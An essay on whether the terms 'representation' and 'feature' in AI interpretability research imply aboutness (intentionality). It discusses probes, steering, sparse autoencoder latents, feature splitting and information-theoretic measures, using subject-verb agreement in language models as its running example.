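# Whether "Representation" and "Feature" in AI Interpretability Are Intentional Notions

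## The claims in question and what "intentional" means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside neural networks to try to explain how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a very large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network turns inputs (a photograph, a stretch of text) into useful outputs (a label, a guess at the next word). Training doesn't produce a description of what the weights do, so researchers have to supply one, usually by saying that the network "represents" something or "contains a feature" for it.

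In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report finding "internal representations of emotion concepts" in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe "plural noun" features "which cause the LLM to produce plural verb forms". Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features", a line quoted in a philosopher's post on this vocabulary, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*

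In ordinary speech a representation is always *of* something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, or aboutness. If the researchers' words imply it, anyone who uses them needs to explain what makes a pattern of numbers about plural nouns, or about anything. If they don't, the words may only be shorthand for correlations and causes.

### The running example

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Given the words "The key to the cabinets", it computes a probability for every possible next word. "Is" should get a higher probability than "are", because the subject is "key". But a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", would give "are" the higher probability. Linguists call a misleading noun like "cabinets" an attractor.

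Researchers use phrases of this kind as a standard test. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests models from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) to a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on 1,200 such prompts, which pair a subject with an attractor of the opposite grammatical number. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, conclude from many behavioural tests that modern models are sensitive to sentence structure and don't just follow the nearest noun.

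As the network turns input words into output probabilities, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each word. Suppose these vectors contain a state with two readings, singular and plural, the way a gauge has readings. The reading depends on the subject noun and affects the verb, making "is" more probable than "are" when it is singular and less probable when it is plural.

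Real networks come fairly close to this. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, point out that any mechanism for the task has to store the subject's number, move it to where the verb goes, and favour the matching form there. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, they found that 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) capture the main channel for this. The fully trained model got 94.8% of their test pairs right. Its errors came on sentences with an attractor of the opposite number, so a real network is prone to the mistake "The key to the cabinets are".

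The two-reading gauge is still a simplification. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural features from plural nouns in Pythia-70M, an even smaller model, it produced singular verbs. The matching singular features had a weaker effect. They infer that the network marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, roughly as English adds an ending to "keys" and nothing to "key". On that view, "reads singular" would often mean "shows no plural mark". The example still works, because the absence of a plural mark is also informative.

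### How researchers look inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activation vectors. In the example, they would run the network on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations, and train the probe to recover the number from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about number. Millière and Buckner stress that this is only a correlation. The information might have no effect on the verb.

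To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Ablation removes information. For instance, Yao and colleagues replace a component's activations with their average over many sentences, so that the component no longer distinguishes singular from plural. They also swap in the activations from a partner sentence ("The keys to the cabinet") and measure how far the prediction moves towards the verb form that fits that sentence.

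Steering instead adds a vector to the model's activations. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion. They averaged the activations for each of 171 emotion words and subtracted the average across emotions to get an "emotion vector" for each word. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

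Sparse autoencoders address a different problem: single neurons are often hard to make sense of. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention a neuron in an image classifier that is highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list (32 times longer in their case), in which all but a few dozen entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from it. The entries are called latents or, very often, "features". In a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents that Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. People arrive at that description by reading the passages. Solinsky and Pakhomov admit that it is a matter of "subjective human judgment" whether the latents match the units that the network itself works with.

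### Intentionality and its marks

Intentionality is the property of being about something. An intention to buy milk has it, but so do a fear of a dog and the belief that Paris is in France. The word comes from the Latin *tendere* and suggests a mind aimed at its object. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as a power of minds and mental states to be about or stand for things. It seems better to leave minds out of the definition, because part of the dispute is whether anything else can have the property.

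Intentional states have some typical marks:

- They are about something, usually something other than themselves. A fear of dogs is not a dog.
- They can be wrong. Someone can believe that it is raining when it isn't.
- They can concern what does not exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar if there had been no Caesar, but Ponce de León could search for the fountain of youth without there being one.
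- They present their object in one way and not another. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for the planet Venus. A person who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is.

If the state in the example is intentional, it is about the subject of the sentence, and it is wrong if it represents the subject of "The key to the cabinets" as plural. In that case it also represents a situation that doesn't exist, because the subject is singular. The last mark is harder to apply. "Plural subject" and "subject ending in -s" fit mostly the same nouns, though "men" fits only the first. If the state has a definite content, there should be an answer to which of the two it represents.

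The marks are not equally important. Not every intentional state has every mark. Knowledge, for example, is surely about things, yet nobody can know something false. Even simple instruments have a weak version of the last mark. A compass carries information about the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, even though polar bears live there, because no law of nature connects the needle's direction to the bears.

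The capacity for error is a more demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a contrast from Paul Grice to explain it. Smoke means fire and can't be mistaken, because there is no smoke without fire, but a person can shout "fire" when nothing is burning. Millière and Buckner also treat the capacity for error as what distinguishes a representation from a mere causal effect. If they are right, showing that an internal state varies with the subject's number and affects the verb is not enough to show that the state is about the subject's number.

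### Vehicle and content

On a map, the lines of ink are the vehicle, the thing that does the representing, and the content is what they represent, such as a river running east of a town. The vehicle and the content have different properties, since the line is blue and a millimetre wide and the river is neither. The content is also not quite the same as the land itself, because an old map may show a bridge that collapsed years ago.

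In the example, the vehicle is some part or pattern of the activations, and its content (if it has one) is "the subject is singular" or "the subject is plural". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that the vehicle is what interacts with the rest of the system. Later layers receive only numbers. So probes and interventions give direct evidence about vehicles, and a researcher needs a further argument to show what content a vehicle has.

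*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows with quotations that interpretability papers use "feature" both for parts of the network and for the properties those parts detect, sometimes within one paper. Much of the confusion over the word comes from conflating these two meanings.

### Two senses of "representation"

In the thin sense, "representation" means any intermediate activation of a network, whatever it does. Even an untrained network with random weights has representations in this sense. In the substantive sense, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, and the fact that it does so helps to explain the system's behaviour. Harding ties the substantive sense to claims such as "if the system had not represented this property, it would have failed at the task". Such claims make no sense if "representation" just means "activation".

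Her main observation is that many explanations in language-model research presuppose the substantive sense, even though the field mostly uses the word in the thin one. In one of her made-up cases, BERT, an earlier language model, has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To assess that suggestion, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a noun or a verb, and to do so incorrectly. In another case, GPT-3 reads "she" as the patient and "he" as the doctor in a sentence about a doctor and a patient. The proposed explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male.

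The observation holds even if neither explanation is true, because it requires only that they can be true or false. Harding leaves room for an error theory, on which networks have no internal representations of linguistic properties and all such explanations fail. But her two cases are toy examples, so they show how this type of explanation works, not how common it is. She relies on other writers on interpretability to show how common it is.

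How widely this point applies is debatable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply it to feature-based explanations generally, which they count as representational. They guess ("presumably") that researchers call activations "representations" because those researchers assume that activations encode something the network can use.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, are more permissive. They think the engineering use of "representation" is fine for comparing and manipulating internal states, and that only bigger claims need philosophical justification. They criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different models become alike internally because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it is that the models' activations show similar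 patterns of similarity between inputs. Landau and Keren reply that this resemblance can't establish what any of the activations represent.

Harding seems right that the burden often arises earlier. An engineer who compresses a "representation" to half its size needs only the thin sense of the word. But someone who says that BERT mistook a noun for a verb already assumes a standard of correctness, even without making a grand claim about reality.

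Harding also limits her claim to subpersonal representations, those of a system's components. A patch of a person's visual cortex may represent something, but it is the person who believes that it is raining. Similarly, a state in one layer of a network could represent a sentence's subject as plural without the network as a whole believing anything, since belief plausibly requires more than representation.

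### Definition, application and mind

Whether "representation" and "feature" are intentional notions can mean three different things.

Asking whether a term is intentional can mean asking whether its definition includes aboutness. The definition of a sparse autoencoder latent doesn't, because a latent is just an entry in a list of numbers. Williams and colleagues, however, define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about things outside the system, so their definition does include aboutness.

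Whether a term is intentional can also be a question about what people commit themselves to when they apply it. A researcher who calls a latent the "plural noun feature" is doing more than giving its position in the list. She might mean only that the latent's activity correlates with plural nouns, in which case activity on a singular noun weakens the correlation. But if she calls that activity a mistake, she is relying on a correctness condition, something that would have to be true for the state to be right. The definition of a latent doesn't contain one. Solinsky and Pakhomov try to be cautious about this. In what they call a behaviourist framework, a feature gets its meaning from the causal chain between prompt and output, and they allow talk of "meaning" in a more human sense only loosely. But they also describe features as symbols that denote. So even when a term's definition doesn't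 involve aboutness, people may still use the term in a way that does.

Whether these notions are intentional can also be a question about minds. Brentano held that all and only mental states have intentionality. If he was right, any network with states that are about something has mental states. One objection is that sentences and maps are about things but have no minds. A common answer is that their intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from people using them to express thoughts. This answer doesn't fit a network's internal states very well, because nobody wrote them to communicate anything. Other philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, have tried to show that non-mental things can be about something without deriving their intentionality from a mind.

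Sofroniew and colleagues claim that Claude has representations of emotion concepts, but deny that this implies any subjective experience of emotion. Experience is only one part of what people mean by a mind, so this denial doesn't address Brentano's thesis that only mental states are about things. Anyone who says that a network's states are about things but that the network has no mind has to reject that thesis or treat the aboutness as derived from us.

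## What researchers mean by "feature"

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "feature", and many say so. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found it "quite challenging to create a satisfactory definition of a feature". They discussed three candidates and didn't fully commit to any. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says, "Satisfying formal definitions are elusive", but adds that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found people using the word for neurons, directions, sparse autoencoder latents and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a task). They attribute this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

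Aboutness comes in at a different point under each of the two meanings of "feature". If a feature is a property of the input, then "plural subject" is a feature of the sentence "The keys are here" whether or not any network ever processes it, and aboutness comes in only when someone says that a network *represents* that feature. If a feature is a part of the network, such as a direction, then aboutness comes in when someone labels that direction the "plural subject" feature.

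### Features as properties of the input

The broadest definition Elhage and colleagues discussed is that a feature is any function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns a value to each input. Under this definition, whether a sentence's subject is plural is a feature, and so is the number of times the letter "e" occurs in the sentence. They thought this was too broad, because the features they had found formed reliably in different models and seemed basic. For example, "cat" and "car" are features, but "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of features. The definition can't explain that difference, because all four are functions of the input. Adding cat + car to cat − car and halving the result gives "cat", so mathematically either pair could be the basic one.

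They also considered defining features as properties that humans can understand, but objected that this leaves out too much. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. On this definition, the structure would become a feature once a chemist understood it, even though the network hadn't changed. The definition is still in use, though. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) describes features as human-interpretable properties that model activations encode. "Encode" adds a relation between the network and the property, and that relation still needs explaining.

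For most of their paper, Elhage and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property that a sufficiently large network "will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Vision models above a certain size reliably contain neurons that respond to curves, so being a curve is a feature. They call this definition "slightly circular". The circularity matters for aboutness because a definition that uses the word "representing" can't help to explain what representing is. If the word only means that the neuron responds to the property, the definition is no longer circular, but then nothing in it concerns aboutness.

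The definition also has a practical problem. Elhage and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is not much help with properties that researchers have only seen spread across several neurons, and they say these are much more common.

### Features as parts of the network

Many researchers think of features as computational primitives, the basic variables of the algorithm that a network runs. Just as an engineer who has only a program's machine code can try to work out which variables the original program used, an interpretability researcher tries to work out which variables a network uses. According to Williams and colleagues, a core working assumption of the field is that features are the fundamental components of neural networks.

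A variable in this sense only has to play a role in the computation and doesn't have to be about anything. But the definition assumes an algorithm with a definite list of variables, and nobody has shown that a large language model has one. If several different algorithms describe the same network equally well, "the variables of the algorithm" doesn't refer to any one set of variables.

A more geometric definition avoids that assumption. An activation vector with 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. Joshi and colleagues generalise this slightly, so that a feature is "simply a subspace", which could be a line, a plane or something larger. They treat whether it means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead defines features as directions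 "corresponding to interpretable concepts". Unlike the purely geometric definition, this one requires an account of correspondence, which is what most of the philosophical dispute is about.

The interest in directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which in its usual form says that networks store concepts as vectors that add together, and that a concept's strength is the length of its vector. Suppose W₁ is the direction for "plural" and W₂ is the direction for "animal". A word that is strongly plural and weakly animal would then have an activation vector like 3W₁ + 1W₂, plus whatever else the network stores about it. If the directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, a researcher can measure how plural the word is by projecting the vector onto W₁, which gives 3. The classic evidence is that in some models the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man",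 plus the vector for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen".

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes a weak version, on which some concepts work like this, from a strong one, on which all of them do. The weak version has decent support from probes and steering. Several studies have found the strong version false for particular models. An early formulation also required every feature to be one-dimensional, and later work refuted that. (A concept like the day of the week, which goes round in a circle, might need a plane.)

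The hypothesis that features are directions is only interesting if "feature" means a property. If a feature is a direction by definition, the hypothesis is automatically true and no experiment could refute it. Elhage and colleagues come close to this point when they note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They also say that features are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activation vectors is supposed to be linear.

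If features are directions, a network with 512 neurons could represent far more than 512 of them, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are *almost* at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

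Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction. That interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. The experimenters supplied all five features in this experiment, so they already knew what the features were, but a language model comes with no list of its features.

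Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a one-layer language model and extracted a large number of interpretable latents. Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Since then, many researchers have used "feature" to mean an SAE latent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts this technical meaning and treats the relation between such features and human concepts as an open question. It seems right to define the term before asking that question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that other researchers now say "latent" because "feature" has too many meanings.

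Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that 10–50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE can be "dead", meaning they never or almost never activate. If features are defined as latents, a dead latent is still a feature, but it is hard to see what it could be about.

### A definition that includes a concept

In the same survey, Barez and colleagues themselves define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space "whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of that concept. For the plural feature, this means that a researcher can predict from the activation whether the concept is present, and that raising or lowering the activation changes the model's behaviour in plural-related ways. They deliberately leave the structure's shape open. They also warn that finding one such structure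 doesn't show it is the only one. For instance, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be just one of several structures that encode refusal.

This definition is closer to aboutness than the others because it ties a part of the network to a concept. But prediction and causal influence are not enough to establish a correctness condition, so the definition doesn't make it a mistake for the plural structure to activate on a singular noun.

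### Comparing the definitions

Two cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, the model gets worse without a certain unit, but no human can say what the passages that activate it have in common. In the second, a unit is active exactly when a sentence's subject is plural but has no effect on anything the network does. Under the property definitions, the question is whether the property that the unit tracks counts as a feature.

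| Definition of "feature" | Sense | Does it mention aboutness? | Where aboutness returns | Indescribable unit | Idle unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Property | No | "The network represents it" | Counts | Counts |
| Human-interpretable property | Property | No | "The network represents it" | Doesn't count | Counts |
| What a large enough network gives a neuron | Property | Only through the word "representing" | Already in the definition, if "representing" is substantive | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
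| Computational primitive | Internal | No | The label | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Linear direction | Internal | No, unless it must correspond to a concept | The label | Counts, with the same exception | Counts |
| SAE latent | Internal | No | The label | Counts | Counts |
| Structure predictive of and causally relevant to a concept | Internal, paired with a concept | In part | The label | Unclear | Doesn't count |

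The third row includes "probably" because training tends to drop what isn't useful, as it did with the three less important features in the toy network. A large network is therefore unlikely to have a neuron dedicated to something it never uses, although the definition doesn't rule it out.

The last row is marked "unclear" because two parts of the survey are in tension. Barez and colleagues say that a concept doesn't need a natural human description and that only some concepts are human-interpretable, but they introduce the word "feature" by tying it to a "human-interpretable concept". The broader reading seems better. If a state could be about something only when a person could name it, its content would depend on the vocabulary of whoever was studying the network.

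The idle unit causes more trouble in practice, because a direction or an SAE latent can count as a feature even if the network doesn't use it. Someone who found the idle unit would naturally call it the "plural subject feature", and readers would assume that the network uses it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known named feature is the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) named it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* after the passages that activate it most strongly. Anthropic reports that it responds to the bridge's name in English and to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The company also says that its features for particular places and people respond to images as well as names.

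The response to the Greek rules out one simpler alternative to the label, that the latent detects only the English words "Golden Gate". Whatever the latent tracks is more abstract than a string of letters.

When the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, so the label fits the strong activations much better than the typical one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the concern that naming features after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". The weak activations may be noise, but the definition of a latent gives no reason to discount them, since it includes small values as much as large ones. Whoever calls the latent "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" has decided which activations matter, and that decision is part of the claim about its content.

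Steering gives evidence about how a latent affects the model's output. For a short time Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the chatbot with this latent turned up, and it kept bringing conversations round to the bridge. The latent is therefore connected to the bridge both by the inputs that activate it strongly and by its effect on what the model writes. At high strengths it is a good candidate for a feature in Barez and colleagues' sense, since it predicts the concept and affects its expression. However, turning a latent up doesn't show what its weak, everyday activations do.

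### Labels written by machines

The SAE that contains the bridge latent has 34 million latents. A person who spent one minute on each, without breaks, would need about 65 years to label them all, so researchers use language models for much of the labelling. They give a model passages on which a latent is strongly active, and it writes a description, such as "plural nouns". They score the description by how well it predicts whether the latent will be active on passages that weren't used to write it.

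Joshi and colleagues argue that people conclude more from this procedure than it supports. People conclude that the latent corresponds to the concept in the description, but the test shows only that the description separates passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. A latent could pass the test and still have no effect on what the model does. Joshi and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that such scores can be high even on random structure, where there is presumably nothing for the labels to describe. They compare this to topic modelling, an older technique that clusters documents by the words they contain, where a label can make an arbitrary cluster seem meaningful.

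Requiring a good score still rules out many descriptions, because one that fails to predict a latent's activations is wrong as a summary of when the latent is active. But a high score doesn't settle whether the latent is about anything, and its significance depends on the score the same procedure would give on a network with no meaningful structure.

### Feature splitting and uniqueness

The number of features an SAE finds depends on how many latents researchers give it. With more latents, one feature often becomes several, which is called feature splitting. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on the word "bank" in both financial and geographical passages. In a larger SAE, it might split into "investment bank" and "river bank", which looks like progress, but it might also split into latents that respond only to the word itself. At the extreme, as *Open Problems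 in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, an SAE that keeps getting larger and sparser has one latent for each piece of data.

Features also vary between SAEs of the same size. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, often fewer than 50% of the features match. Frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. Broader clusters of related features may be more stable than individual ones.

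The latents an SAE learns depend on its training text too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a study in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. The latents also don't capture everything in a model's activations. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the approximation from an SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

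A made-up example shows how two SAEs can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose a layer stores whether each noun is plural and whether it refers to a human. Let N and H be perpendicular directions of length 1. The layer adds N for a plural noun and subtracts it for a singular one, and adds H for a human noun and subtracts it for any other. Then "doctors" has the vector N + H, "keys" has N − H, "doctor" has −N + H and "key" has −N − H.

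Latents can't be negative, so an SAE that encodes the two facts separately needs four latents: plural, singular, human and non-human. Two are active for every noun, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. Another SAE could use its four latents for the four kinds of noun: plural human, plural non-human, singular human and singular non-human. Then only one latent is active for each noun, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct all four vectors perfectly, but training penalises total activity, so it favours the second SAE, which has no latent for "plural".

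### A failure, or no single answer

One reading is that the methods have failed so far. The network has true features, and SAEs find them only partly or split them in the wrong places. In the noun example, this would be correct if later layers used only N to choose the verb. Number would then be the variable the network uses, and the second SAE would have split it. An SAE couldn't detect this, because it decomposes activations and not the mechanisms that act on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also lists this limitation.

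Barez and colleagues make the hope behind this reading precise. They suppose that each activation vector is a sparse combination of directions from a true dictionary, plus a little noise. The SAE succeeds if training recovers that dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Mathematical results guarantee that the dictionary is recoverable when its directions are close enough to perpendicular, but in large language models they probably aren't. To get around this, a 2026 study by Miller and colleagues retrained the language model together with the SAE and forced the directions towards right angles. Each activation in the retrained model then has a unique description that an SAE can reliably recover, but this doesn't show that the original model had a unique decomposition.

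The other reading is that no single correct decomposition exists. Williams and colleagues argue for it from the philosophy of science. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level. They explain a neuron's firing by ion channels opening and closing without concluding that the neuron is less real than the channels. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, and feature splitting is not a defect. Anthropic's researchers have wavered between the two readings. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research journal, they write that they keep finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these are the "true features", and that features may be "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

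Williams and colleagues have a good answer to feature splitting, where a coarse latent and its finer parts are plausibly two levels of detail, like "dog" and "terrier". But their pluralism about purposes can't explain why two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data for the same purpose but from different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. Some of this mismatch is probably a shortcoming of the method, even if no perfect method would settle on one list. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and not as the true features, which fits either reading of the mismatch.

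Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for what the equally good decompositions have in common. They compare the decompositions to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which assign different numbers to the same points but describe the same geometry. In the noun example, one SAE has a single "plural" latent and the other has two plural latents, but checking whether either of the two is active still reveals whether a noun is plural. So the claim that the network distinguishes plural from singular nouns holds on both decompositions, but the claim that it has a plural *feature*, in the sense of a single latent, holds on only one.

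## Information: when an internal state carries facts about an input

A network can distinguish plural from singular nouns only if its activations differ systematically between them. Such a difference is usually described as the activations carrying information about number, and most accounts of representation start with this kind of information. Harding proposes three criteria for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The first is that a pattern of activations "bears information about" a property Z. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something, and one is almost identical to Harding's information criterion. Neither Harding nor Yetman thinks that information is enough by itself.

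Harding uses "pattern of activations" to mean all the activation vectors that the network produces over some collection of inputs. A single vector carries no information in the technical sense, so a claim about information is always a claim about a range of inputs. Similarly, an engineer learns nothing from a needle pointing at 4 until she knows where it points under other conditions.

### Mutual information

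Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For a property Z with possible values z, it is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a property that never varies has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average entropy that Z still has once the activations h are known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

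Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 sentences through the network in the running example, 500 with singular subjects and 500 with plural ones. H(Z) is then 1 bit. The two-reading state matches the subject's number in 900 sentences. In the other 100, 50 singular subjects get a plural reading and 50 plural subjects get a singular one.

The state therefore reads singular for 500 sentences, 450 of which have singular subjects. Given a singular reading, the subject is singular with probability 0.9 and plural with probability 0.1. The remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, and it is the same after a plural reading. So the state carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the subject's number.

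The figure depends on the mix of sentences as well as on the network. If 900 of the 1,000 subjects were singular and the state were still wrong for a tenth of the singular subjects and a tenth of the plural ones, it would carry only 0.211 bits. If all 1,000 were singular, it would carry none, because there would be nothing to predict.

Yetman counts any amount above zero as carrying information, while Harding requires a "sufficiently high" amount. Harding's version seems more useful, since a tiny correlation is easy to find between almost any two things.

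### What a successful probe guarantees

Researchers can't count readings of a real activation vector this way, because a list of 512 numbers almost never repeats exactly. Instead, they train a probe that assigns probabilities to the labels "singular" and "plural" for each sentence. The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average over sentences of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it assigned to the correct label.

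Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how this loss relates to mutual information. The expected loss equals H(Z|h) plus a second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. That term is never negative, so the loss is never smaller than H(Z|h). It follows that

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

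In the example, a probe that always gives the state's reading a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.469 bits. This gives a lower bound of 0.531 bits on the information the state carries, which is also the exact amount. An overconfident probe that gives the reading 99% is correct on the same 900 sentences, but its 100 mistakes raise its loss to 0.677 bits, so the bound falls to 0.323. A bad probe makes the bound weaker but never too high, apart from chance variation in the test sentences. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

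Harding therefore makes her criterion testable by saying that activations bear information about Z if and only if someone can find a probe whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. The inputs must be new because a probe might have memorised its training sentences. Harding also uses new inputs to meet the philosopher Nicholas Shea's requirement that the correlation hold for a single underlying reason and not by coincidence. A coincidence in the training sentences probably wouldn't carry over to new ones.

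### Why information is not aboutness

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(Z;h) = I(h;Z). If the state carries 0.531 bits about the subject's number, the subject's number carries 0.531 bits about the state. But the word "keys" isn't about an activation in a language model. Yetman accepts that this would be a problem if representation were only a matter of information. To avoid it, Yetman relies on the other three conditions, which concern how the system exploits the state.

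Information is also nearly everywhere. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it, but represents the streets and not the ink.

A single state carries information about many properties at once. If every plural subject in the 1,000 sentences ends in -s and no singular subject does, the state also carries 0.531 bits about whether the subject ends in -s. Adding subjects like "men" and "bus" would separate number from ending, but there will always be other properties that the researcher hasn't separated.

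Neuroscientists face the same problem. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If only the red apples in the experiment are ripe, activity that responds to redness will look like a representation of ripeness. They distinguish four relations that researchers should test, three of which they define with information theory:

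- Sensitivity is the share of the feature's entropy that the response captures, I(Z;h)/H(Z).
- Specificity is the share of the response's entropy that the feature explains, I(Z;h)/H(h).
- Invariance is high when, for a given value of the feature, other features make no difference to the response.
- Functionality is the causal relation: later processes get their information about the feature from this response.

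In the running example, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.531, because the subject's number and the state's reading each have an entropy of 1 bit. A whole activation vector would have much lower specificity, because it also varies with topic, tense and other properties of the sentence.

Suppose 200 of the sentences, 100 with each kind of subject, have an attractor before the verb, and all 100 mismatches occur there. Given the subject's number, the reading has 0.469 bits of entropy. Given the number of the noun nearest the verb as well, it has 0.2 bits, because it has 1 bit in the fifth of sentences with an attractor and none in the rest. Invariance to the nearest noun is the ratio 0.2/0.469, or about 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. So the state responds partly to the nearest noun, which we couldn't tell from the 0.531 bits alone. But as Pohl and colleagues stress, these measures only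 compare the features that a researcher thought to include.

### A layer cannot add information

A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same sentence always produces the same activations. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing can lose information about something but can't add any. So a layer's activations never contain more information than the sentence does about whether its subject is singular or plural.

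Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT's activations contain no less information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Activation vectors are points in a continuous space, so two different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, and someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. Since the activations can't contain more information than the sentence either, the two contain exactly the same amount. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it should apply equally to a network with random weights.

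Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that probes measure something other than the information activations carry. The experiments compared BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context, on labelling parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in eleven languages. The estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of them. In Basque it was 2% lower, which can't be true of the actual information, because BERT's activations also determine which word it is and so must carry at least as much as the fastText vector. The estimate was wrong because the probes had limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the activations, and that researchers should study "ease of extraction" instead.

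### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a way to measure something like this. In their example, intercepted coded messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

Usable information depends on a chosen family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes. It is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without the activations, minus the lowest that one can achieve with them. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information but low usable information.

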